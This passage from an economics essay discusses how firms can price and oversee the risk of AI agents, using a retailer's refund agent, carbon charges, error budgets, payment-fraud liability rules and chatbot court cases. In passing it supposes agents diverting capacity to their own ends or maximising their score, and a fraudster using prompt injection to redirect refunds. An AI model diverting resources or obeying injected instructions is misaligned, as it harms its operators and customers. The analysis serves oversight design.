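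Nobody has measured how much capacity real agents divert. To get a rough idea, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values, in three rounds each. Their central answers implied that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. In two of their more pessimistic scenarios, that chance was about 68% and 83%. The central answers may be little more than guesses, because they largely reflect the models' own assumption that diversion is low.

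### What the two models disagree about

The disagreement is mostly about who suffers first when an agent goes wrong. In Pinter, the owner loses the profit that the diverted capacity would have earned, and so buys some verification even without the threat of legal liability. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, bad work passes for good work until much later, and other people bear most of the cost unless the law makes the deployer pay. A refund agent that wastes its employer's computing is closer to Pinter's case, while an agent that breaks into another company's systems is closer to the other.

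*Some Simple Economics of AGI* takes wages as given, but in Pinter's model, rising wages are the only reason owners might buy too much verification. If wages did not rise, only the shared disaster would separate private from social benefits, and owners would buy too little. The rise requires a large part of the economy to change at once, so it has little bearing on whether one retailer should check its refunds more carefully. Prices also restrain agents in the model only if the agents care about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages.

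The two models agree more about the number of agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes a limit on total unchecked, misdirected work, which also limits how many agents may run. Suppose the limit is 10 units, each agent does one unit of work, and 5% of their unchecked work is misdirected. If people check 80% of the work, 1,000 agents may run. If they check half, only 400 may run. A firm that wanted more agents would have to pay for more checking first, which is close to the shift in spending that raises welfare in Pinter's model.

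## Charging units for the risk their agents create

A cap on the number of agents treats a refund agent that could lose millions the same as one that only answers questions about opening hours. The retailer's directors could instead charge each unit for the risk its agents create. Firms already set transfer prices for what one part of the business supplies to another. Under chargeback, a firm bills a unit's budget for a shared service such as computing, while under showback it only reports the cost to the unit. Either could apply to AI agents, but the effect on oversight depends on what the firm bills for.

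### Four ways to bill for the refund agent

Customer service bears a quarter of the refund agent's expected loss. If the firm doesn't intervene, the unit spends $40,000 a year on oversight. That leaves an expected loss of $200,000, of which others bear $150,000. The firm would do best if the unit spent $90,000.

Under showback, the unit's manager gets a regular statement of that $150,000 but pays nothing. The unit's costs don't change, so a manager who only wants to minimise them still spends $40,000. The statement can help a manager who misjudged the risk. One who thought fraud was a quarter as likely as it is would have spent $15,000, and the correct figure would raise that to $40,000. Some managers may also spend more to avoid looking worse than their colleagues, but the firm can't count on that.

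Suppose the firm charges a flat fee of $20,000 a year for each agent. The unit now minimises

20,000 + z + 0.25 × 1,000,000 / (1 + 0.0001z).

The fee is the same whatever z is, so another dollar of oversight saves the unit as much as before, and spending stays at $40,000. A flat fee can only affect whether the unit runs the agent, and a fee high enough to stop a dangerous agent would also stop a harmless one that saves the same amount. The fee also gives the unit a reason to merge two agents into one with the permissions of both, which would let an attacker who tricks the merged agent gain more.

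Suppose the unit buys all its oversight from the security team, which sells its hours at 1.5 times what they cost. The unit stops buying when another dollar's worth of review saves it $1.50, which means 25 / (1 + 0.0001z)² = 1.5, so z is about $31,000. The residual loss rises to about $245,000 and the firm's total cost rises from $240,000 to about $276,000. The markup only moves money between budgets, but the firm is worse off because the unit buys $9,000 less review.

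If review were sold at cost, customer service would go back to buying $40,000 of it. Economists usually advise firms to set a transfer price at the cost of supplying a little more of the service, but that works only if the buyer gets the whole benefit. Customer service gets a quarter of the benefit, so it will buy $90,000 of review if the price is a quarter of the cost.

A risk charge bills the unit for the loss it leaves to others, which is 75% of the residual loss. Together with the 25% it already bears, the unit now pays for all of it and minimises

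z + 1,000,000 / (1 + 0.0001z),

which is the firm's own total cost. It therefore spends $90,000 and pays a charge of $75,000. Raising oversight from $40,000 to $50,000 would already cut its charge by $25,000. An hourly fee taxes care, because the bill grows with every check, whereas a risk charge rewards it.

| What the firm bills for | Oversight | Cost to the unit | Cost to the firm | Unit's gain if the agent saves $150,000 |
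|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or showback | $40,000 | $90,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Flat fee of $20,000 | $40,000 | $110,000 | $240,000 | $40,000 |
| Review at 1.5 times cost | $31,000 | $107,000 | $276,000 | $43,000 |
| Review at a quarter of cost | $90,000 | $47,500 | $190,000 | $102,500 |
| Risk charge | $90,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 | −$40,000 |

The last column shows the launch decision. The firm would lose money on this agent even with the best oversight, but the unit leaves refunds to its staff only under the risk charge. Discounted review leads to the right amount of care, but it also makes the agent cheaper for the unit to run, so the unit still launches it.

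Fees for checks do less harm when a rule fixes the number of checks, because the unit can't save money by skipping any, though it can still save by making each one quicker. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, ran 465 agent-written code changes through the same automated review with three different models. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of code quality went with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, or roughly 22% to 35% fewer for a typical healthy change than for a typical unhealthy one. The reviewing agents took more steps on messy code but didn't find more to comment on. The study was observational, and the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for file size. Still, a unit that paid by the token for compulsory review would have some reason to submit tidy work.

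### Hiding the agent

The risk charge also gives units a reason to conceal their agents. Declaring the refund agent costs customer service $190,000, but hiding it costs only the $90,000 the unit would pay without a charge.

Suppose the agent saves $250,000 a year, so that it is worth running even with the full charge. If the firm discovers one hidden agent in five each year, a unit that hides its agent pays, on average, a fifth of the penalty each year. Hiding the agent saves the unit $100,000, so the penalty must exceed $500,000 to deter it. A unit whose agent saves $150,000 would not launch it if it had to pay the full charge. Launching the agent and hiding it gains the unit $60,000, so a penalty above $300,000 is enough.

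Few directors would take $500,000 from a unit's budget because someone failed to register software. It's probably easier to raise the chance of discovery, and if that chance is 50%, the penalty only has to exceed $200,000. The refund agent is fairly easy to find because it needs an account in the payment system, and engineers can refuse accounts to unregistered agents. An employee who pastes customers' complaints into an unapproved AI tool needs no such account, so this kind of shadow AI is harder to find.

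The firm can also make it cheaper for a unit to declare its agents. Suppose it pays a fixed rebate of $75,000 for declaring the refund agent, whatever the unit spends on oversight. Declaring then costs the unit $115,000, the gap falls to $25,000, and a penalty above $125,000 is enough at the original one-in-five chance of discovery. Oversight stays at $90,000, since a fixed sum doesn't change what the next dollar of oversight saves. The rebate has to be fixed because returning half of whatever the unit had paid would halve the strength of the charge, and the unit would cut its oversight to about $69,000.

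A rebate for declaring an agent also subsidizes running one. With a $75,000 rebate, customer service would gain $35,000 by launching the agent that saves $150,000, while the firm would lose $40,000. The retailer could limit this by paying the rebate only for agents already running when the scheme begins. That would encourage units to declare existing agents without encouraging new ones, but it would not encourage them to declare agents they launch later.

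The finance department could also accidentally remove the incentive by reimbursing customer service for whatever it was charged each year. If the department instead adds a fixed $75,000 to the unit's budget every year, the unit still has a reason to lower its charge, because it keeps the difference.

### Setting the amount

A real firm doesn't know its residual loss, so it has to charge for something it can measure. Carbon fees are a useful model. The UNFCCC's *Microsoft Global Carbon Fee* gives the company's formula as emissions multiplied by a price. The business news site Trellis reports that Microsoft charges $100 a ton for business travel and $15 for other emissions.

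A firm can estimate the most an agent could lose before someone stopped it. This amount depends partly on the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions, two of the risk factors that IMDA lists. Suppose the refund agent may pay out $50,000 a day and the finance department would take 100 days to notice a fraud. The exposure is then $5 million, though payments that the retailer can cancel for a week afterwards would count for less. The firm multiplies the exposure by a yearly rate that depends on the controls in place, perhaps 20% for an agent with none and 2% for one with every control on a list. With every control in place, the charge is 75% of 2% of $5 million, or $75,000. If finance reconciled its accounts every 50 days, the charge would halve, so the unit would have a reason to ask for more frequent reconciliation.

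The firm can then raise or lower a unit's rate based on its incident record. This works better for frequent mistakes than for rare frauds. If every reported mistake raises the rate, the unit may stop reporting them, so the firm should charge less for mistakes the unit reports than for those others find.

A charge encourages a unit to take only the precautions that the formula counts. If the rate depends only on the agent's access, a weekly check of sampled refunds doesn't lower the charge, so the charge gives the unit no reason to do the check. If the formula counts the check, the firm needs evidence that someone carried it out properly, such as whether they caught improper refunds planted as a test.

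Errors in the estimated loss do little damage to oversight. If the firm sets the charge at half the right level, the unit spends about $69,000, and the firm is only about $5,500 a year worse off than with the right charge. At twice the right level, the unit spends about $122,000, and the firm is about $7,900 a year worse off.

The same errors do more damage to launch decisions. If the charge is half what it should be, the unit's total cost is about $148,000, so it launches the agent that saves $150,000, and the firm loses about $45,500 a year. If the charge is double what it should be, the unit's total cost is about $255,000, so it abandons or hides the agent that saves $250,000, which could have earned the firm $60,000. Where an insurer will quote a premium, the firm could use it to check the charge.

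The firm also has to decide who gets the money. If the security team both rates the agents and keeps the charges, it gains by rating them as dangerous.

### Yale's carbon charge

Some of the best evidence on charging units for the harm they cause comes from carbon emissions. Yale University tested four versions of a carbon charge in a randomised pilot on campus buildings, then extended the charge across the campus. *Carbon Pricing Approaches for Climate Decisions in U.S. Higher Education* (Barron, Parker and colleagues, 2020) describes the wider scheme, in which Yale measured the emissions of each administrative unit, such as the law school, charged it $40 a ton and paid it a rebate based on its performance. Units that did better than the campus average gained money and the others paid, so the scheme cost the university nothing overall (Yale Daily News, *With carbon charge, Yale puts price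 on pollution*, 2017).

People responded to Yale's carbon tax in ways that a central office might not have thought of. According to the Carbon Pricing Leadership Coalition's *Yale Tries a Carbon Tax* (2017), some residential halls offered prizes to the students who saved the most energy, and some managers found heating and cooling systems running in empty buildings. A risk charge might similarly lead customer service to notice that its refund agent never uses some of its permissions.

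The researchers regarded the pilot as strong evidence that people who pay for a harm cause less of it, the Yale Daily News reported. Emissions across Yale then fell by 8% between July 2016 and July 2017, but mild weather or unrelated building work could also have lowered them. Casey Pickett, who directed the programme, later told the newspaper (*Carbon Charge program set to fund climate initiatives*) that the fall in energy use was not statistically significant enough to establish that the charge had caused it. By then Yale was charging $20 a ton. It also stopped paying rebates and put the money into a central fund for large projects, because Pickett thought individual units could do only a limited amount with their buildings.

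The researchers base their confidence on a small trial at a university, and Kenneth Gillingham, an economist who studied it, said that people on a campus were "excited to try new things". A customer-service unit probably has more control over its agent than a building manager has over a boiler. It can lower the agent's refund cap the same afternoon, but it can't rebuild the retailer's logging system, so a charge for weak logs would only add to its costs.

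Whoever makes the decisions also has to see the bill. Barron and colleagues point out that students don't usually receive energy bills and that academic departments may not pay for the energy they use. At the retailer, the charge might appear in the whole division's accounts while a team leader who never sees it sets the refund cap.

Companies' experience with carbon prices is less encouraging. *Integrating Climate Into Corporate Finance* (Lyu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,024 listed firms, 697 of which had an internal carbon price. Emissions at firms with a price grew more slowly over the next two years but did not fall overall, and their return on assets was about 3% below the average. Firms chose whether to adopt a price, so those that did may already have been planning to restrain their emissions. The sample also mixes firms that bill their units with firms that only add a notional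 price to their investment plans. Barron and colleagues noted that more than 600 businesses had adopted internal carbon prices, but only 37 had disclosed that the price had changed decisions.

Organisations seem more willing to set a high price when nobody has to pay it. In Barron and colleagues' comparison, universities charged $10 to $40 a ton for carbon but used notional prices of up to $268 to plan buildings. Businesses charged up to $20 and used notional prices of up to $893. The retailer could use a notional price when deciding whether to launch an agent, by counting the loss that others would bear as a cost in the business case. That would be enough to reject the refund agent that saves $150,000, and nobody would have a charge to evade afterwards. But a notional price would give the unit no reason to keep checking an agent once it was running.

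### Error budgets

Software companies can also make a unit bear the consequences of its mistakes by delaying its work. An error budget is the number of failures a service may have in a given period. In *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a model policy from Google, a service that aims to succeed 99.9% of the time and handles a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 times. If it fails more often, the team must stop releasing changes, apart from security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. Thurgood says the policy is not a punishment. Changes cause about 70% of outages in the example, so a pause removes the main cause and gives the team time to deal with the others. Google Cloud (2018) nevertheless describes a freeze on new features as something of a last resort.

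The retailer could set a similar budget for mistaken refunds. If the agent handled 20,000 refunds in four weeks and the target was 99.5% accuracy, it could make 100 mistakes. If it made more, customer service could not launch another agent or widen this one's permissions until accuracy recovered. No money would change hands, but the freeze would matter to a manager whose bonus depends on launches. Like a cap on launches, it would also leave more time for oversight.

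GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* illustrates the administration involved. The software company allows each group about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days, whatever its size. A group that exceeds this limit must put reliability ahead of new features, and exceeding it for three months can bring further restrictions. Managers can grant exceptions, and one group had a temporary limit of about 85 minutes while it worked on long-term changes. GitLab also has to work out whose fault an error was. If more than five groups exceed their limits in a month, a central team investigates before the report goes out, since a shared system may have failed. Thurgood's policy likewise lets a team carry on with new features if another team's service caused the outage. Neither document includes data on whether its rules reduced outages.

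Error budgets would be harder to apply to agents, because computers count failed web requests automatically, whereas a person usually has to find a mistaken refund. If customer service did the counting, it could stay within budget by checking fewer refunds, so the count would have to come from finance or from customers' complaints. An error budget also would not prevent rare disasters, since a unit could stay within its 100 mistakes every month until the $5 million fraud.

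### Bills for cloud computing and AI

Charging units for computing is now common. In a survey for CloudZero's *ROI in the AI Era* (2026), 64% of organisations used chargeback, yet their measured efficiency, the share of revenue left after cloud costs, had fallen. This is weak evidence on whether chargeback works, because CloudZero sells tools for managing cloud costs and did not adjust for companies' growth rates. But it suggests that billing units is not enough to hold down a fast-growing cost.

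The FinOps Foundation's *State of FinOps 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,192 people who manage technology spending. Of those who answered the question, 98% managed spending on AI, up from 31% two years earlier, but they said it was harder to allocate to business units than spending on ordinary computing. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 companies in which 21% learned what their agents had spent only afterwards, from logs and similar records. Another 30% relied on spending caps built into the platforms they used. A company that can't tell which unit's agent ran up a bill will also struggle to tell which unit's agent created a risk.

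The respondents to the FinOps survey also had trouble rewarding prevention. "Once you fix it, it's gone", one said of wasteful spending, and asked how developers could get credit for avoiding it. One suggestion was to lower the chargeback for teams that perform well. A risk charge falls automatically when a team takes a precaution, provided the formula accounts for that precaution.

Ordinary chargeback for AI can unintentionally discourage oversight. Suppose the retailer bills customer service for every token its agents use, and the unit runs a second agent to check the first one's refunds. The unit pays for all the checking but would have borne only a quarter of the losses it prevents. As with human review, the retailer could bill the unit for a quarter of the checking agent's token costs, while still billing it in full for the refund agent's.

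### The case for central funding

No single unit has much reason to buy oversight that serves every agent at once. Suppose a monitoring system costs $200,000 a year and would cut the expected annual loss on each of the retailer's 20 smaller agents by $15,000. The firm would net $100,000 a year. But a unit that bears a quarter of its agent's losses would save only $3,750, so it would refuse to pay a $10,000 share of the cost. Even a unit that bore all its agent's losses would rather let the others buy the system. The directors can solve this by paying for it centrally.

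Central funding also takes less work than charging each unit. Barron and colleagues rate the administrative effort as high for a carbon charge, because someone has to meter each unit, and low for a central carbon fund. In the FinOps survey, 60% of teams worked as a central group that sets standards and helps other units manage their own spending.

The strongest argument for central funding may be that it gives units a reason to declare their agents. If the security team provides $90,000 of oversight free, customer service bears only its quarter of the remaining $100,000 loss. Declaring the agent then costs customer service $25,000, while hiding it costs $90,000, so the firm needs no penalty for hiding it.

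But the unit would then gain $125,000 by launching the agent that saves $150,000, while the firm would lose $40,000. Other units would do the same, and the reviewers' queue would grow. The security team would also have to defend its budget every year, which would get harder the better it did its job, because there would be fewer incidents to cite.

The retailer could combine the two approaches by paying for the $90,000 of oversight centrally and charging customer service $75,000 for the residual loss that others bear. Declaring would cost the unit $100,000, only $10,000 more than hiding, so a penalty above $50,000 would be enough to deter hiding. Because of the charge, the unit would still have a reason to take precautions that reviewers can't take for it, such as lowering the refund cap. But the unit would not be paying for the reviewers, so it would still want to launch the agent that saves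 $150,000. The directors would therefore have to test each business case against the full $190,000.

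## What happened when losses from payment fraud were reassigned

The retailer's directors can only guess how customer service would respond to a risk charge. There is firmer evidence from payments. Regulators and card networks have moved the cost of fraud between banks, shops and customers several times, and researchers have compared fraud under the different rules. The refund agent also faces much the same threat as a bank, because attackers want it to send them money.

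### The cheapest preventer

A common principle in law and economics is that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970).

Suppose a trick diverts customers' refunds to a fraudster and costs $100,000 a year. The company that supplied the refund agent could block the trick for $10,000, the retailer could block it for $40,000, and customers can't block it at all. If the supplier bears the loss, it spends the $10,000. If the retailer bears the loss, it spends $40,000 or pays the supplier less than that to block the trick. If customers bear the loss, the trick probably continues, because thousands of people who each lose a little are unlikely to join together to pay the supplier. Who bears the loss therefore matters most where the parties can't easily bargain.

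### Cash machines in America and Britain

When a customer denies having made a cash withdrawal, either the bank or the customer has to prove their case. Anderson compared which side had to do so in different countries. In the United States the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the bank won unless the customer could prove it wrong, which was almost impossible.

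Anderson and Moore report in *Information Security Economics* that British banks nevertheless spent more on security than American banks and suffered more fraud. They suggest moral hazard was the reason, because staff knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously and grew careless. The banks probably also lost a source of warning, since a bank that has to answer each complaint learns where its machines are failing.

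The higher spending doesn't fit the simple model of the refund agent, in which a unit that escapes most of the loss spends less. Anderson attributes this to American banks spending their money more effectively. If so, a security budget is a poor measure of care, and a large one in customer service shouldn't reassure the retailer's directors.

At first, British customers paid for disputed withdrawals unless they could prove they hadn't made them. Anderson writes that epidemics of fraud eventually ended the banks' complacency. Britain now requires payment firms to refund most payments that a customer did not authorise, so the firms bear that loss, as American banks already did.

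This evidence is suggestive but thin, because it compares a few countries instead of one country before and after a change, and neither paper gives amounts. The countries may have differed in other ways, such as the age of their banks' machines or the skill of local criminals.

### Chip cards in American shops

There are much better fraud data on the American move to chip cards. The information on a card's magnetic stripe never changes, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which makes a copy nearly useless. But the chip protects a purchase only if the bank has issued a chip card and the shop has a terminal that reads it.

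Before October 2015 the bank that issued a card generally bore the loss from counterfeit cards used in shops. From then on, the card networks charged the loss to the shop if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted chips or neither had. The networks had announced the change in 2011 and 2012 and gave petrol stations until October 2020.

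A new terminal cost an estimated $200 to $1,000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (2015), which also cited a survey in which a third of small businesses had not heard of the chip standard. Security Magazine's *EMV Merchant Adoption Slower Than Expected* (2016) reported that only 37% of shop locations were ready four months after the deadline. Some of the delay may have been sensible. At 9 cents of counterfeit fraud per $100 of sales, roughly the rate on some debit networks in 2015, a shop with $100,000 in annual card sales would lose about $90 a year. A $500 terminal would take more than five years to pay for itself, although counterfeiters might well have targeted shops without one.

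Chip adoption rose after fraud losses were reassigned. Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States*, found that the share of in-person spending made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, for both credit cards and ordinary debit cards.

The effect on fraud was less clear. American debit payments run over two kinds of network. Visa, Mastercard and similar networks traditionally required a signature, but stopped in 2018. Others, such as STAR, grew out of cash machines and traditionally use a PIN. The table shows fraud in shops, in cents per $100 spent. The 2023 figures come from Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026).

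| Type of fraud | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | 1.6 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

Counterfeit fraud fell by almost half on the PIN networks before rising a little. On the signature networks it dipped to 6.6 cents in 2017, then returned to its starting level. Hayashi suggests that skimming may explain part of this rise. Criminals copy a card's stripe with a hidden device, then make a counterfeit with a damaged chip so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. The issuing bank is generally liable for such a payment, so a shop with a chip terminal has little reason to refuse it.

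The chip also doesn't verify that the person holding the card is its owner. Many other countries introduced chips together with PINs, but American credit cards and signature debit networks did not. Fraud with lost or stolen cards on those debit networks roughly tripled. A shop that wanted to stop this fraud could not make a card network require a PIN.

These figures cover debit cards from larger banks. The new rule applied to almost every shop at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and counterfeit fraud might have risen much further without chips. But the figures do show who bore the losses. On the signature networks in 2021, shops lost 7.9 cents per $100, banks 4.3 cents and cardholders 2.5 cents. Before the shift, banks had lost more and shops less. By 2023, cardholders' losses had risen by a further 0.8 cents, while those of banks and shops had fallen.

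The rise for cardholders is odd because their protection under the law and network rules did not change between 2011 and 2021. Hayashi suggests that more people may have been slow to report lost cards, or that banks may have begun to ask more of cardholders before refunding them in full. If banks did, they shifted some of their losses to cardholders without any change in the rules.

Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no surge in online fraud immediately after the chip migration, unlike in many other countries. The rate of online fraud on debit cards instead rose gradually over the decade. Between 2021 and 2023 it jumped by more than 10 cents per $100 on the PIN networks, but these handled only 5% of online debit spending. Accounts of the migration often say that fraudsters moved online, where websites don't read the chip. Some surely did, but the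 gradual rise could also have come from the general growth of online crime.

### Britain's compulsory refunds

British banks already had to refund payments that customers had not authorised, but not payments that fraudsters had tricked customers into making. Banks treated someone who sent money to a fake builder or investment fund as having authorised the transfer. Many large banks signed a voluntary code on refunds, and in 2023 they returned 68% of what their customers lost in this way. Firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding TSB, which had not signed but guaranteed refunds.

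Since 7 October 2024, the sending bank has had to refund an eligible victim, usually within five business days, and can recover half from the bank that received the money. The rule covers up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending bank may deduct up to £100. It can refuse a customer who took too little care, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rule does not cover international payments or transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges.

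The change was bigger for the receiving bank, which had generally paid nothing before, even if it had signed the code. It runs the account that collects the stolen money, so it can notice when a new account takes in several large transfers and empties within the hour. A sending bank that had been refunding most of its customers' losses could now reclaim half, so its incentive to stop outgoing scams may have weakened.

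Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, found that losses over the main instant-payment system fell by about 21% from their 2023 level, or £73 million a year. Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this narrowing would have happened by chance, since extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. But the worst firms had been receiving 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best, and that gap is too wide to be mostly luck. In interviews, firms described holding back risky payments and monitoring incoming money more closely. One said the industry was more responsive "because we have to pay people out". In the refund agent example, too, most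 of the gain comes from raising the share of losses borne from very small to moderate.

Figures from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, are less encouraging. They show scam losses rising by 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million (FStech, *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*, 2026) and by 22% in the first half of 2026 to £316 million (Business Quarter, *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m*, 2026). UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and it includes international payments and larger companies. Frontier Economics counts a scam when the payment is made, and only if the victim reports it within six months. UK Finance (2026) objects that dating scams by transaction gives an incomplete picture, because victims of investment and romance fraud may take a long time to realise what has happened.

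If investment scams take up to 18 months to come to light, many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 were for scams older than the rule. Such scams should account for few claims by the spring of 2026, 18 months after the rule began in the autumn of 2024. Most of the 2026 cases were also purchase scams, which victims presumably notice when the goods fail to arrive. The fall in the first year looks real, but it may not have lasted.

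Some of the fraud has moved to payments outside the rule. Losses from international scams had been fairly flat since 2020, but rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer group Which? (2026) also pointed to a sharp increase in scams between accounts at the same bank, which the compulsory scheme does not cover either. Frontier Economics could not say how much of the international increase the rule had caused. The estimated net benefit is £17 million to £29 million a year. If the rule caused the whole international increase, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

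#### Did customers become careless?

Banks feared that people who expected a refund would stop checking whom they were paying, or would invent scams. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the 18 months to March 2026 firms returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. This is higher than Frontier Economics' 65% because it leaves out losses that the rule doesn't cover. Firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. They confirmed that customers had made up claims in only 0.2% of cases.

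I would not read too much into these low numbers, and neither did the banks. They told the evaluators that the caution test is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could prove. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and people don't take less care because of a refund they haven't heard of, so the fear that refunds make customers careless has not been properly tested yet.

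#### Who paid

Banks paid the same total in refunds, because the higher refund rate offset the lower losses. But they spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting. Victims gained about £73 million a year, with £39 million from extra refunds and £34 million from avoiding losses they would previously have borne themselves. The effect varied widely between firms, with one firm's yearly refund bill falling by £14 million and another's rising by £18 million.

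Banks argue that others could prevent fraud at lower cost. In the first half of 2026, 58% of the cases started on online platforms and another 16% on telecoms networks. A platform that takes down a false advertisement may stop hundreds of scams at once, whereas a bank has to stop them payment by payment. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, has an interest in having others share the losses, but the argument is fair, and the rule charges platforms nothing. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use.

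### Laws that make firms report breaches

American states took a gentler approach to stolen personal data. Starting with California in 2003, they required firms to tell people when their information had been stolen. The laws made security failures public and gave people a chance to protect their accounts, but did not make firms pay for any identity theft that followed.

States adopted breach disclosure laws in different years, which allows a better comparison than any of the payment cases. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, and many victims never complain or never learn how the thief got their details.

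In Britain, publicity alone had even less effect. A year before the refund rule, the regulator began publishing how much fraud each large bank suffered and how much it refunded. Frontier Economics found that firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but that the figures did not directly lead to major changes, and customers did not leave the banks that performed poorly. Showback would probably have a similarly limited effect at the retailer.

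### Control, evidence and the burden of proof

Moving the loss worked best where the party that received it could do something specific to reduce it. Shops could buy a terminal, and receiving banks could watch their own accounts. It worked poorly for stolen cards, because shops could not stop their use without a PIN. For the refund agent, customer service should therefore be charged for losses that depend on the refund cap, the agent's permissions and the weekly checks, all of which it can change. If only engineering can change a setting, customer service should be able to require the change, or engineering should bear that part of the loss. The supplier should bear losses caused by a weakness in the model itself, as far as the law and the contract allow.

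Whoever assigns the loss also needs facts that are hard to dispute. The chip rule depended on whether the shop had a terminal that could read the card, which the parties could check. The British test of customer care calls for judgement, and firms applied it so differently that one rejected more than a quarter of claims on that ground while others rejected none. A firm running agents would do better to base its rule on recorded facts, such as the agent's permissions that day, the version of its instructions in use and whether a person had opened the refund. Somebody other than the deploying unit should keep those records, since the unit would gain from gaps in them.

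A rule that looks strict on paper can have little effect, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the retailer's policy makes customer service pay for every wrongful refund that finance can prove was the unit's fault, and finance can prove this one time in 25. The unit's borne share is then 4%, and it spends $10,000 on oversight. If instead the unit pays unless it can show that the fault lay elsewhere, and it succeeds one time in 25, its share is 96% and it spends about $88,000.

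A drawback of reversing the burden is that the unit will sometimes pay for a failure that was not its own. Britain limited disputes between the two banks by splitting losses equally, whichever bank was more careless. The retailer could likewise fix shares in advance for customer service and engineering. Like the British cardholder, a customer who says a refund never arrived cannot see inside the system, so the retailer should have to show from its own logs where the money went.

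## Liability for harm done by AI agents

Suppose a customer returns a $600 coffee machine, and a fraudster tricks the retailer's refund agent into sending the $600 to a different account. The agent needs approval to refund more than $500, and an employee approves this refund partway through a long list. By the time finance notices, the fraudster has diverted $5 million in the same way. The retailer rents the agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model. As of December 2026, the retailer would bear nearly all of the loss.

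### The customer and the retailer

The customer has the easiest claim, because the retailer owed the $600 before the agent did anything, and paying the wrong person doesn't usually settle a debt. Courts have had more questions to decide when an AI system promises something its owner never meant to offer.

The best-known ruling concerns a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, which the airline's rules did not allow. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website and, according to Business Law Today, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called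 the second argument "a remarkable submission" and ruled for Moffatt.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, rejected a similar defence from a beauty company, which argued that its chatbot was a third party. The chatbot had falsely described the company's two managing directors, both doctors, as medical specialists. The court treated the answers as the company's own conduct, according to the law firm Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. The judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, orders the company to pay €260, and the directors face detention only if the company breaks the court's order. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) instead describes the ruling as holding the two doctors liable. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

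These are small cases, but DLA Piper sees in them a possible trend towards holding companies liable for what their chatbots say, however careful the companies were. The security writers Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted in Willison (2026), favour this. They argue that if a firm had to pay for its employees' mistakes but not for its AI's, it would have a reason to replace its employees with AI.

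A Chinese court has been more lenient, though with a different kind of defendant. A user relied on an AI app's description of a university campus that did not exist. The app had promised ¥100,000 if it was wrong and told the user to sue. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* explains that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, holding that an AI system is not a legal subject and that its promise did not bind the company running it. The company ran a general-purpose app and was not describing its own products, so a retailer whose agent promises a refund would have a weaker argument.

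As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable American ruling. A month later, a US judge let an activist's defamation suit against Google over false AI-generated statements go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### The excuse that the AI acted alone

California has barred Air Canada's argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's *Civil Code*. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers the model maker, the vendor and the retailer.

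The statute removes one defence but does not make anybody liable. A defendant may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was more at fault. The retailer could say that nobody would have foreseen the fraudster's exact wording. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the reply that a general kind of failure can be foreseeable even when a particular instance isn't. Security teams have known about prompt injection for years, so the retailer's argument would probably fail, and the retailer would do better to blame the vendor.

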